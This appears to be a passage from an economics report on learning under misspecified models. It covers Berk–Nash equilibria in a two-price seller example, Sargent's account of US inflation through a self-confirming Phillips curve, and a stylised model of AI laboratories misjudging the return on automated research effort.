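The second condition applies Berk's theorem with the misfit for each action weighted by σ(a), the share of the time that the learner takes that action. These shares would not matter if some θ were right about every action, because its misfit would be zero whatever the shares. When every θ is wrong about at least one action, the best fit is a compromise that gives more weight to the actions the learner takes most often.

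The action and the belief depend on each other, so we have to solve for both together. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the learner has finitely many actions and his model does not, roughly, treat things that really happen as impossible. In some cases, he has to vary his action to be in equilibrium.

### Why the seller can't stay at either price

In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a seller who has no costs and can charge either 2 or 10. Sales vary randomly, averaging 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10. His average revenue is therefore 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, and if he knew this he would always charge 2.

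He believes instead that

sales = α − β · price + noise

with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true points has α = 42 and β = 4, so both numbers are outside his ranges. Every line that he considers possible is too flat, which means that he underestimates how many customers a high price drives away. Given α and β, he expects a revenue of 10(α − 10β) at the high price and 2(α − 2β) at the low one. The high price looks better to him if α is greater than 12β.

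Suppose he always charges 2. The lines that fit his sales perfectly satisfy α − 2β = 34, and the only one within his ranges has α = 40 and β = 3. This line predicts that he would sell 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so he would switch to the high price.

Now suppose he always charges 10. The lines that fit perfectly satisfy α − 10β = 2, and his ranges contain a segment of them, from α = 33 and β = 3.1 to α = 37 and β = 3.5. All of these lines predict at least 26.8 sales at a price of 2, for a revenue of at least 53.6. He is getting only 20, so he would switch back.

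So an equilibrium has to include both prices, and the seller must expect the same revenue from each, which requires α = 12β. Let σ now stand for the share of the time in which he charges 10. If the noise is normal with variance 1, the divergence at each price is half the squared gap between true and predicted sales, and the misfit is

K = ½(1 − σ) · (34 − (α − 2β))² + ½σ · (2 − (α − 10β))²

When σ is small, the best α is 40, the top of his range, because he would need 42 to fit both points. With α = 40, sales at the low price fit a slope of 3 and sales at the high price fit a slope of 3.8. The best compromise is

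β = (3 + 92σ) / (1 + 24σ)

The best-fitting slope rises quickly from 3 as σ increases. An error in the slope changes predicted sales by five times as much at a price of 10 as at 2, and the fit depends on squared errors, so one observation at 10 affects the estimate as much as 25 at 2. The two prices have equal expected revenue when β = 40/12 = 10/3, and the best-fitting slope takes this value at σ = 1/36. If he charges 10 more often than this, the low price looks better, and if he charges it less often, the high price does, so σ = 1/36 is the only equilibrium.

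| How he sets the price | Best fit | Revenue he expects at 2 | Revenue he expects at 10 | Price he prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | α = 40, β = 3 | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| Always 10 | α from 33 to 37, β from 3.1 to 3.5 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 | 2 |
| 10 once in 36 periods | α = 40, β = 10/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | either |

In equilibrium, the seller expects to sell 33⅓ units at the low price but sells 34, and expects to sell 6⅔ at the high price but sells 2. His expectations stay wrong even though he keeps trying both prices indefinitely.

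Yet his forecast of average revenue is exactly right. He earns 68 in 35 periods out of 36 and 20 in the remaining one, which averages 66⅔. The forecast is right because the best-fitting slope makes the average of price times forecast error equal to zero, and price times sales is revenue. He would find nothing wrong if he compared only his total revenue with his forecast, but he would soon find errors at both prices if he checked each one separately.

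### How the switching works

In this equilibrium the seller charges 10 about once for every 35 periods at 2, but he doesn't choose between the prices at random. In each period he charges whichever price looks better, and the evidence from that price eventually makes the other one look better. If α is fixed at 40, each period at 2 pulls his estimate of β down towards 3, and each period at 10 pulls it up towards 3.8 with 25 times the weight. After one period at 10, he needs about 35 periods at 2 before his estimate falls below 10/3 and the high price looks better again. Random variation in sales makes the gaps between high-price periods irregular. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a typical gap is 35 periods, give or take a dozen.

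If he began by charging 10 for 100 periods, he would then charge 2 for roughly the next 3,500. By then the share of high prices would have fallen to 1/36, and he would start switching between the two prices. Esponda, Pouzo and Yuichi Yamamoto developed the general method for proving such results in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019). They approximate how the shares of actions change with a differential equation, or something close to one, in which the shares move towards whichever action is best under the current best-fitting model. Applied to the seller, the method shows that the share of high prices converges to 1/36 with probability one.

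The example follows Nyarko's *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991), which showed that the price itself never converges. In his setting, a seller whose model contained the true demand curve would settle on the best price, though a correct model doesn't guarantee this in general.

### Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

A second seller has the same customers but thinks only two demand lines are possible, the true one with α = 42 and β = 4 and a much flatter one with α = 7 and β = 0.5. His model is correct in the technical sense because it contains the true line. He starts out 95% sure of the flat line, which predicts 6 sales at the low price, so he expects 7.4 sales there on average and a revenue of 14.8. He charges 10 instead and sells 2 units, as both lines predict. His sales therefore never change his belief, and he charges 10 forever.

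This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed in the early 1990s. The learner's beliefs are true about the actions he takes but may be false about actions he never tries. In a Nash equilibrium, beliefs are also true about the actions not taken, so a lone decision-maker does what is best. The next table compares the three equilibria.

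| Equilibrium | What the seller charges | Sales he expects at 2 (truth: 34) | Sales he expects at 10 (truth: 2) | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | always 2 | 34 | 2 | 68 |
| Self-confirming | always 10 | 7.4 | 2 | 20 |
| Berk–Nash with the wrong model | 10 once in 36 periods | 33.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 |

The seller with the correct model earns less than a third as much as the one with the wrong model, because he never tries the low price, where a single sale would almost certainly correct his beliefs. The seller with the wrong model has already sold at both prices many times, and further sales don't correct his error.

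Esponda and Pouzo show that their concept covers all three cases. If the model contains the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. If, in addition, all the best-fitting values imply the same results for every action, including those not taken, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. They call this second condition strong identification.

A milder requirement, weak identification, matters more for learning. It means that whenever several values tie for the best fit, they predict the same results for the actions the learner takes. It holds for the second seller because his two lines give different predictions for the low price but the same prediction for the high price, which he charges. It also holds whenever the model contains the truth, because any value that ties with the truth must predict the same results for those actions. It fails for the fair coin in the first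 section, where the learner thinks the chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75, because the two values fit equally well but give different predictions for every toss.

A wrong model doesn't always lead to a wrong action. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker pays progressive taxes but thinks the marginal rate, the tax on the next unit of income, is the same at every income. Suppose the tax is a quarter of the square of income, income equals effort plus noise, and the disutility of effort is half its square. The best effort is then 0.67. If the worker fits a straight line with an intercept to her tax bills, her model is false, but its slope equals the true average marginal rate at her income, so she still chooses 0.67. If she instead assumes that tax is proportional to income, she mistakes the average rate for the marginal rate, which is twice as high, and chooses 0.8.

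In another example, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then sees a second one. The two performances are independent, so a worse one usually follows a very good one, and a better one usually follows a bad one. His model ignores this, so he concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts. He incurs a penalty for dishonesty when he criticises good work or praises bad work, which restrains him a little. If that penalty is twice the distance between the performance and the average, he praises only the best 19% of performances, although half are above average. He gives both praise and criticism often enough to collect plenty of evidence about each, and that evidence keeps supporting his mistake.

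### Which actions can last

If a learner's action settles, almost all of his data in the long run come from that one action. A version of Berk's theorem then shows that his belief concentrates on the values that fit those data best. He kept choosing the action because it was best given his belief at the time, so it is also best given the belief he ends up with. Esponda and Pouzo make this argument rigorous and prove that if actions converge, the limit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. For the first seller, neither price alone is an equilibrium, so he cannot settle on either one.

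The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, but Esponda and Pouzo found a partial converse in 2016. Their learner's payoffs vary slightly at random, so his behaviour changes smoothly with his beliefs. Under weak identification, any equilibrium with such payoffs can be the long-run outcome for some starting belief, if the learner can make small mistakes that disappear over time. He begins convinced that the equilibrium action is right and keeps taking it because the action itself doesn't produce strong evidence against it.

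Without weak identification, some equilibria cannot last. Suppose the learner with the fair coin can pay 0.6 before each toss to receive 1 if it lands heads, and that he sees every toss whether he bets or not. If he gives equal weight to 0.25 and 0.75 as the chance of heads, a bet looks worth 0.5 and he refuses it, so never betting is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But his belief keeps swinging between the two values, as the first section showed, and he bets whenever he is sure of 0.75. Always betting is also an equilibrium, and it ends when he becomes sure of 0.25. He keeps starting and stopping, and the share of tosses on which he bets never settles, so his behavior is less predictable than the seller's.

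Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) proved a general version of this in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*. An action can be the long-run outcome only if it is a best choice for each of the best-fitting values, not just for some belief over them, because the learner will at some point come close to certainty in each one. The paper calls such an action a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium. Some decision problems have none, and in those the learner's actions cannot converge.

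They also give a condition for an action to be stable. If it is strictly better than every alternative under any belief over the best-fitting values, then a learner whose starting beliefs are close enough to those values will settle on it with probability as close to one as we like. From other starting points, the outcome may depend on luck. When the learner wrongly thinks that his actions don't affect the results, he has some chance of ending up in every equilibrium of this kind, as long as his starting belief excludes nothing in his model. If there are two, a few early observations can determine which one he reaches.

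The error in the seller's final beliefs need not be proportional to the error in his model. Esponda and Pouzo describe an example by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii about a woman learning her own ability from successes and failures. Her chance of success is her ability times her effort, plus a base rate that she slightly underestimates. She puts in effort only to learn, so she tries less as she becomes surer of her ability. Suppose her ability could be 0.2 or 0.6 and is in fact 0.2, and the base rate is 11% but she thinks it is 10%.

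As she becomes sure that her ability is 0.2, her effort falls. When it reaches 0.025, she succeeds 11.5% of the time. Her model predicts 10.5% for low ability and 11.5% for high ability, so the evidence now favours high ability. The same is true at every lower level of effort, and she ends up wrongly certain that her ability is high. If her error about the base rate were smaller, this would still happen, but at a lower level of effort.

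Proofs of convergence exist for narrower settings. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium when the learner's prior and the noise in his observations are both normal. For cases where the learner never settles, Esponda and Pouzo have a procedure that narrows down the possible actions. It starts with all the actions, keeps only those that are best under some belief that fits a mixture of the remaining ones, and repeats this until it removes no more. Every action that the learner takes infinitely often survives. If only one action survives, he converges to it, but both of the seller's prices survive.

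### Learners who experiment

The sellers so far have cared only about revenue in the current period. A patient seller might accept lower expected revenue today to learn about demand. The second seller, who is 95% sure of the flat line, would expect to lose 5.2 in revenue by trying the low price once. But he sees a 5% chance that the low price brings in 68 per period instead of 20. That chance is worth an average of 2.4 in each later period, so the test pays for itself if he looks three periods ahead. Self-confirming mistakes last when the learner is impatient, when a test is expensive, or when he is almost certain of the answer.

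Patience doesn't remove mistakes that come from a wrong model. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the shares of a patient learner's actions settle, and weak identification holds, they settle on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. By then he expects to learn nothing more from the actions he is taking. An untried action might still teach him something, but he rejects it, so he must expect a lower immediate payoff from it. Fudenberg and colleagues likewise find that only uniform Berk–Nash equilibria can be long-run actions, however much the learner cares about the future.

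Patience can make it harder for a learner to settle on an action, though. Esponda and Pouzo report that Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack found cases in 2017 where forward-looking learners always see some benefit in another experiment, so their actions never converge, while a short-sighted learner's would.

### The limits of the theory

The theory assumes that the learner never doubts his model, which is a strong assumption for the first seller. If sales vary with a standard deviation of 1, each time he charges 10 he sells about 4⅔ standard deviations less than he expects. Under his best-fitting line, sales that low would happen about once in 650,000 tries. He sees them about once every 36 periods, and each time he concludes only that the slope is a little steeper than he thought. A real shopkeeper would probably give up the model after the second or third time.

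The overconfident worker in the first section gets no such warnings, because his results fit his false belief perfectly. Both cases are Berk–Nash equilibria, but we should expect the worker's to last much longer. Esponda and Pouzo take the model as given and leave open which wrong models survive. A later section of this report covers other work on that question.

The theory also assumes that the learner faces the same decision repeatedly in a world that doesn't change. The seller's customers are the same in every period, and a high price today doesn't drive them away tomorrow. But in research, what a laboratory discovers this year changes what it can discover next year.

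*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015; journal version 2021) extends the theory to situations that change. The learner sees the current state, such as the size of a stock, and his action affects the next one. He may be wrong about how states and actions lead to later states. The best-fitting value depends on how often he takes each action in each state, and his actions partly determine which states he reaches.

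Because the learner plans ahead, he could also steer towards a state to learn from it, so the extension adds a condition called exhaustive learning. He must come to believe that nothing he could do, in any state, would change his mind. If this condition holds and his strategy and the frequencies of the states settle down, the result is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

This covers more real decisions, but it still requires long-run frequencies, which exist only if similar states keep coming back. A shop's stock rises and falls, so its owner sees the same levels many times, whereas AI software mostly improves, so a laboratory passes each level of quality once. The theory may describe a laboratory whose growth rates stay steady for years and which makes much the same budget decision each time, but probably not one in the middle of a takeoff.

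## The Federal Reserve's model of inflation and unemployment

American inflation was low around 1960, reached double digits in the 1970s and fell sharply in the early 1980s, after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), the economist Thomas Sargent attributed the high inflation to a mistaken belief that the Fed's own policy seemed to confirm. The central bank's wrong model fits everything that happens, so the bank sees no sign of its error, unlike the seller in the last section, who often saw sales that his model made almost impossible.

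The belief concerned the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In their summary of the book *The conquest of American inflation*, Sargent and Söderström (2000) recount how Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found such a curve in American data in 1960 and suggested raising inflation to reduce unemployment. Policymakers took the advice and inflation rose, but unemployment did not fall on average. Later in the decade, Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman developed the natural-rate theory, which could explain this. According to the theory, inflation reduces unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. Once they expect it, unemployment goes back to its natural rate.

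### A trade-off that the policy confirms

Sargent's model assumes that the natural-rate theory is true and that the government doesn't know it. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, write the true relations as

unemployment = u* − θ · (inflation − expected inflation) + shock

inflation = target + shock

Here u* is the natural rate, θ is the effect of surprise inflation on unemployment, and the government chooses the inflation target. People work out the target, so they expect inflation to equal it. Average unemployment is therefore u* whatever the target, and the best target is zero.

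The government instead fits a line, unemployment = a − b · inflation, to its data. It wants both to be low, so it minimises the sum of their squares. According to its line, the best inflation target is ab/(1 + b²).

Suppose that u* is 5% and θ is 1, as in Cho and colleagues' simulations, and that the government starts with a target of zero. Inflation varies a little by chance, and whenever it is higher than expected, unemployment is lower. The government fits the line unemployment = 5 − inflation, so it expects 2.5% inflation to bring unemployment down to 2.5%. It raises the target to 2.5%, but people expect the higher inflation, and unemployment stays at 5%. The government concludes that the curve has shifted and fits a new line to the new data.

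| Target | Average unemployment | Fitted line for unemployment | Target the line recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5 − inflation | 2.5% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 7.5 − inflation | 3.75% |
| 3.75% | 5% | 8.75 − inflation | 4.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 10 − inflation | 5% |

The process stops at 5%. In general, the fitted slope b equals θ, and the line passes through the average point, so a = u* + θ · target. Substituting these values, setting the target equal to ab/(1 + b²), and solving gives a target of θ·u*.

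At this target, the true relation is unemployment = 5 − (inflation − 5) = 10 − inflation, which is exactly the line the government has fitted. Its forecasts are as good as anyone's could be, but it thinks zero inflation would bring 10% unemployment, when unemployment would still be 5%. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, like the case of the seller who never tried the low price. Sargent (2008) notes that in such equilibria, wrong models that match the historical data can survive and influence policy.

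Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that even a government that knows the theory ends up at 5% inflation if it sets inflation after people have formed their expectations. If people expect zero inflation, the government gains by choosing 2.5%, so they won't expect zero. It has no reason to surprise them only when they expect θ·u*, which is 5%. To do better, it would have to commit itself to low inflation in advance. We therefore can't tell from average inflation whether a government is mistaken or unable to make a credible promise.

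The outcome is worse if the government uses the usual Keynesian method of predicting inflation from unemployment, rather than unemployment from inflation. QuantEcon's online lecture *Self-Confirming Equilibria* credits Robert King and Mark Watson with documenting how much the direction of the fit matters. If unemployment varies as much for reasons unrelated to inflation as it does because of surprise inflation, a one-point difference in unemployment goes with only half a point of inflation. The government concludes that one point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points, and it chooses inflation of 2 × 5 = 10%. In Sargent and Söderström's simulation of the Keynesian version, inflation also starts near 10%.

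### What a varied policy would reveal

The government could discover its error by changing the target often enough. Suppose that people anticipate each change. The changes then add to the variation in inflation without affecting unemployment, so the fitted slope becomes

b = θ · s² / (s² + V)

where s² is the variance of the random shock to inflation and V is the variance of the target. In Cho and colleagues' simulations the shock has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The table gives the result for targets that vary around an average of 5%.

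| Standard deviation of the target, in points | Fitted slope | Target the line recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.4% |

How much a central bank learns from changing its policy depends on how large the changes are relative to the noise. A central bank with poor control of inflation needs bigger changes to learn the same amount, because its accidental surprises keep producing a real short-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment. People also have to expect the changes. If they are slow to notice a higher inflation target, it acts as a surprise and reduces unemployment until they catch up.

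The government in the model has no reason to run this experiment, because it believes it already knows how much unemployment zero inflation would cause. Cho and colleagues call this an experimentation trap. The government would want to try low inflation only if it already suspected that the trade-off was an illusion.

### How chance starts an escape

If the government weights all its data equally, it settles at 5% for good. But if it suspects the economy is changing, it gives less weight to old data. If each observation loses 1% of its weight per period, its weight halves every 69 periods, and the estimates are about as precise as those from 200 equally weighted observations. The fitted slope then has a standard error of about 0.07, so it keeps moving by small amounts.

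Cho and colleagues worked out which sequences of random shocks are most likely to free the government. In these sequences, the shocks to inflation and unemployment have the same sign. For example, a surprise 0.3-point rise in inflation would normally lower unemployment by 0.3 points, but a random 0.3-point rise in unemployment at the same time cancels the effect. For a while, unemployment seems not to respond to inflation.

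If this lowers the fitted slope from 1 to 0.93, the government reduces its target by about 0.2 points. That small reduction works as an experiment in which inflation falls and unemployment doesn't rise, so the fitted trade-off weakens and the government reduces the target again. Close to the equilibrium, beliefs move back towards 5% inflation on average, and only luck can overcome this. Cho and colleagues find that further out, beliefs move towards zero inflation on average, so luck is needed only to start the process.

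In a 1,000-period simulation that Sargent and Söderström report, inflation starts near 5%, drops almost to zero, stays there for a long time and then slowly climbs back until another escape begins. It climbs back because a steady target near zero leaves only accidental variation in inflation, which really does reduce unemployment. As the data from the escape lose weight in the government's estimates, the trade-off reappears and the government starts to exploit it.

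Cho and colleagues prove that escapes become exponentially rarer as the government discounts old data more slowly. Faster discounting makes escapes more common, but the government also forgets sooner what it learned from an escape. In *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation*, Sargent and Noah Williams show that the results also depend on which parts of its Phillips curve the government expects to drift, and that some assumptions produce instability and cycles.

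Escapes were also much more frequent when Cho and colleagues gave the government a richer model, with past inflation and past unemployment in its regression. The government could then learn that lower inflation raises unemployment only briefly, without having to conclude that no trade-off exists at all. The extra variables add nothing in equilibrium, so a government that judged them by their usefulness there would have dropped them.

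### Tests on American data

Sargent tested the story by giving his model government the actual American data and comparing the inflation it would have chosen with what happened. Sargent and Söderström concede that the fit is bad. The Keynesian version partly matches the acceleration of the 1970s, but its recommended inflation is below the actual rate from 1973 until 1990. The other version doesn't even match the rise up to 1970. They interpret the misses as support for the story, because the old methods would have recommended lower inflation before Volcker brought it down. That helps explain Volcker's policy, but it makes the policy of the 1970s harder to explain.

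In *Shocks and Government Beliefs* (2004), Sargent, Williams and Zha obtained a much better fit with monthly data from 1960 to 2003. The government in their model still leaves expectations out of its Phillips curve, but it believes that the curve's coefficients drift at random. They estimated the speed and pattern of this drift, which earlier tests had fixed in advance, by choosing the beliefs that best explained the inflation the Fed produced.

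The model's forecasts of inflation one month ahead had a typical error of 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.36 and 0.40 for two standard statistical models without economic theory. Four years ahead, the errors were 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 and 2.8. In January 1973, when inflation was 3.3%, the model forecast a steady rise, while the better of the statistical models gave a fall about the same probability as a rise.

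According to the estimates, the government saw the largest trade-off between inflation and unemployment around 1973. It thought that holding inflation at 2% would cause a great deal of extra unemployment. Its estimate of that extra unemployment stayed high until the early 1980s, when it fell almost to zero. Sargent and colleagues then simulated the same shocks with the government's beliefs fixed at certain dates. With its beliefs from January 1964, much of the two inflation surges of the 1970s disappears. With its beliefs from December 1973, inflation stays around 10% to the end of the sample.

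These results support the idea that changing beliefs drove policy, but they undermine the trap. Surprise inflation turned out to have almost no effect on unemployment, so the self-confirming rate of inflation was 2.24%, barely above the 2% that Sargent and colleagues assumed was the Fed's goal. The high inflation of the 1970s was a temporary departure from the equilibrium, and they abandon escapes as the main explanation for why it ended.

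The policy record also doesn't look like a trap, which requires a nearly constant target. American inflation changed by several percentage points within a few years. If people anticipated much of that variation, it should have exposed the error, and there is evidence that it did. When Sargent and colleagues estimated the drift from the government's regression alone, without requiring it to explain policy, the estimates implied that the government expected low inflation to raise unemployment only slightly, and often to lower it. A government with those beliefs would have avoided both inflation peaks of the 1970s.

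The model matches history only if the government reacts far more strongly to recent data. Reducing the variance of the estimated drift by a factor of 10,000 gives almost the same perceived costs as the regression alone. So the model fits because the Fed supposedly discarded evidence that would have corrected its beliefs. Sargent and colleagues find this plausible because they read the Fed's transcripts as showing policymakers preoccupied with the latest figures. They also cite a study of the Fed's main forecasting model, whose estimate of the unemployment cost of lower inflation changed considerably between 1996 and 2003. This is evidence that the Fed revised its views quickly in later decades, but not that it held these particular beliefs in 1973.

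### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is bad luck, meaning that large shocks in the 1970s, such as jumps in oil prices, raised inflation and unemployment together, and the following decades were calmer. Sargent and colleagues acknowledge that several statistical studies had difficulty detecting any change in the Fed's policy rule, as one would expect if luck were the cause. But the same shocks produce much less inflation in their replay with the beliefs of 1964, which seems to count against luck.

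That replay is a weaker test than it looks. In the model, every lasting movement in inflation is the Fed's choice, and only the month-to-month noise is chance. But the data are twelve-month inflation rates, so a single jump in oil prices raises the measured rate for a year, and that increase would count in the model as the Fed's decision to raise inflation.

Another explanation is that the Fed accepted the natural-rate theory and aimed for its best estimate of the natural rate, but the estimate was wrong. Sargent, in a comment on work by Christina and David Romer, reports their view that this had happened by 1970. The economist Athanasios Orphanides originated the argument and also applied it to the economy's potential output. The natural rate is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it directly and a lot of noise obscures its slow changes.

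*Why Inflation Rose and Fell* (Primiceri, 2006) models policymakers who underestimate both the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation. For illustration, suppose that the natural rate is 6%, the central bank thinks it is 5% and holds unemployment there, and each point of unemployment below the natural rate adds half a point to inflation every year. After ten years, inflation is five points higher. If the bank also thinks that inflation fades by itself, it will be slow to see that anything is wrong.

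Once inflation is high, Primiceri's policymakers think that reducing it would cause too much unemployment, so they wait. They eventually do reduce it, because the equilibrium in his model has low inflation and their mistakes disappear as they learn. Sargent and colleagues report that his model fits about as well as a purely statistical one. They object that people's expectations in his preferred version don't respond to the government's policy. When he let expectations respond, the fit was substantially worse.

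Sargent and Söderström consider the most popular explanation among economists for the fall in inflation to be that better theory led to better policy. In this account, the Fed learned the natural-rate theory correctly, gave up trying to reduce unemployment through inflation, and let Volcker bring inflation down. The timing fits, since the theory spread in the years before his disinflation. But a government that knows the theory also needs a way to commit itself to low inflation, and Sargent and Söderström say that such mechanisms are rare in practice. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, doubted that the Fed was aiming for unemployment much below the natural rate. Without that aim, it would not be tempted to raise inflation and would not need a commitment mechanism.

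Michael Parkin and Peter Ireland argued instead that policy never changed. In their account, the Fed always chose the inflation rate that a government would choose if it couldn't commit to a policy in advance, so inflation rose and fell with the natural rate of unemployment. With θ = 1, the natural rate would have to rise eight points for inflation to go from 2% to 10%. With the near-zero θ that Sargent and colleagues estimate, the natural rate would have to move much more, but they estimate that it was constant at about 6%.

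Christopher Sims pointed out to Sargent and colleagues that nobody had put these explanations into one statistical comparison. Each paper tests its own model against a statistical benchmark, which doesn't tell us which of two models is right if both score well. On present evidence, the Fed's errors about the economy explain more of the 1970s than a stable self-confirming mistake does, but it is unclear whether the more important error was about the trade-off or the natural rate.

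Sargent also wrote a 2005 paper with Timothy Cogley in which the Fed does notice the evidence. The government weighs three models of the Phillips curve, and one that the data have almost discredited still determines policy because it predicts that ending inflation would be disastrous. Suppose that inflation and unemployment are both 5%, and the government wants to minimise a loss equal to the sum of their squares, which is now 50. It is 95% sure that ending inflation would raise unemployment only to 6% for a year, a loss of 36. But it puts a 5% probability on a model in which unemployment would reach 20%, a loss of 400. The average loss from ending inflation is about 54, which is more than 50, so the government leaves inflation alone and never gets the data that would rule out the second model.

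## A laboratory that sets its research effort by a wrong model

A laboratory that uses AI systems to do AI research has to decide how much effort to put into that research, and it judges the decision by the progress that follows. It is therefore in a position like that of the government in Sargent's model. Economists first worked out the mathematics for a single worker.

### The overconfident worker

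The overconfident worker in the first section produces (ability + effort) × return, apart from noise, and is certain that his ability is 2 when it is 1. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, worked out how much effort such a worker ends up making. If an effort of a costs him a²/2, the marginal cost of effort is a and the marginal benefit is the return, θ, so his best effort equals the return. The true return is 1, so his best effort is 1.

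Suppose he starts with the right estimate of the return. He puts in an effort of 1 and expects to produce 3, but he produces 2. Because he never doubts his ability, he concludes that the return is only 2/3 and cuts his effort to 2/3. His output falls to 1.67, below the 1.78 he expected, so he lowers his estimate again. The process ends when his effort and his estimate of the return are both 0.618, because he then produces the 1.618 he expects.

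If he had to keep his effort at 1, his estimate would have stayed at 2/3. His belief becomes less accurate because he can change his effort in response to what he learns, and Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating. In their example, a manager who overrates himself blames his team for disappointing results and takes over more of the work, which makes the results worse and leads him to blame the team even more. They also prove that beliefs in such situations end up further from the truth when a wrong decision does more damage, because people mistake the damage for further evidence of bad circumstances.

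Two experiments support the theory. In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020), people answered sets of questions without knowing what share of their correct answers would count. Overconfident participants seem to have misjudged this share as the theory predicts. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* finds that letting biased people experiment and gather new information can make their beliefs worse. Both experiments concern individuals who misjudge their own ability, so they are only weak evidence about companies.

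### Two laboratories

Now let a be a laboratory's effort on automated research and θ the return on that effort. Let α stand for everything else that produces progress, such as growth in compute, measured by the amount of automated effort that would have the same effect. Progress in each period is

(α + a)θ + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and effort again costs a²/2. In truth α = 1 and θ = 1. The best effort is therefore 1, which gives progress of 2 and a payoff of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. These numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real laboratory.

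Dana runs Laboratory A. She credits most progress to compute and is certain that α is 3. Axel runs Laboratory B and is certain that α is 0, which is an extreme version of counting researchers but not their computers. Both learn θ from their own results.

If Dana puts in an effort of a, progress averages 1 + a, and her best-fitting θ is the one that makes (3 + a)θ equal to this. She then chooses the effort that equals her θ. Where she settles, both conditions hold:

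a = (1 + a)/(3 + a), or a² + 2a − 1 = 0

The positive solution is √2 − 1, or 0.414. For Axel, the best fit is θ = (1 + a)/a, so a² − a − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is 1.618. Both solutions are Berk–Nash equilibria.

| | Best decision | Dana (α = 3) | Axel (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated return | 1 | 0.414 | 1.618 |
| Effort | 1 | 0.414 | 1.618 |
| Progress forecast | 2 | 1.414 | 2.618 |
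| Actual average progress | 2 | 1.414 | 2.618 |
| Payoff | 1.5 | 1.328 | 1.309 |
| Payoff expected from an effort of 1 | 1.5 | 1.157 | 1.118 |

Both directors forecast their own progress perfectly, yet they think the optimal effort would leave them worse off than they are now. Dana expects an effort of 1 to leave her 0.17 worse off per period, but it would leave her 0.17 better off.

Suppose both start with the right return and an effort of 1. Each keeps its effort fixed until the average result is clear, refits θ to that result alone, and then changes its effort.

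| Round | Dana's effort | She expects | She gets | Axel's effort | He expects | He gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 2.67 |

Dana's estimate moves steadily away from the truth. Axel's overshoots and then partly corrects itself.

The two resting points are also stable. A director who believes that the return is θ puts in an effort of θ, so progress averages 1 + θ, while the forecast is (α + θ)θ. The average surprise is therefore

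1 + (1 − α)θ − θ²

For Dana this is positive when θ is below 0.414 and negative when it is above. For Axel the sign changes at 1.618. Good surprises raise the estimate and bad ones lower it, so after a disturbance each estimate drifts back to the value where the sign changes. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, given some limits on effort and returns, beliefs converge with probability one for people who overestimate α, as Dana does. For this kind of model, the result holds even if they plan ahead.

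Esponda and Pouzo, who use the same model as an example, show that there is only one equilibrium if the cost of additional effort rises at a constant or increasing rate. But they assume that α is above zero, and Axel has a second equilibrium, in which he is sure that the return is zero and makes no effort. His model then predicts no progress whatever θ is, so the progress of 1 that arrives every period cannot change his estimate. This equilibrium is fragile, because even an effort of 0.1 would bring average progress of 1.1, which he could explain only with a return of 11.

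Heidhues and colleagues find that underconfidence usually does less harm than overconfidence because its effects are self-limiting. Axel's learning partly corrects itself, but he still loses slightly more than Dana, even though his error about α is half as large. Heidhues and colleagues derive their bound on the harm from underconfidence in a different version of the model, in which the task is to match an action to the circumstances.

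Dana might also abandon automated research. She expects a payoff of 3.5 at the start but ends up with 1.328. If another project offered 1.4, she would switch to it, although automated research with the right effort would give her 1.5. Heidhues and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which an overconfident person gives up a good task because he expected too much of it.

These losses depend on the assumption that other sources of progress add to automated research. If progress were α × θ × a, Dana would still overestimate α threefold, but she would underestimate θ threefold, so she would get their product right and choose the best effort. Heidhues and colleagues show that a wrong belief about ability is always harmless in the long run only when ability and the return affect output through one combined quantity, as they do in this product. So it matters for a real laboratory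 whether compute multiplies the work of AI researchers or produces progress alongside it.

### Testing the error

As long as effort stays the same, no amount of data can expose either mistake. Heidhues and colleagues imagine a person who looks back over an infinite record, uses his final beliefs to work out the noise in each result, and finds that its distribution exactly matches the one he expected. The distributions would not match if somebody forced him to use two different levels of effort, because he is wrong about how results differ between them.

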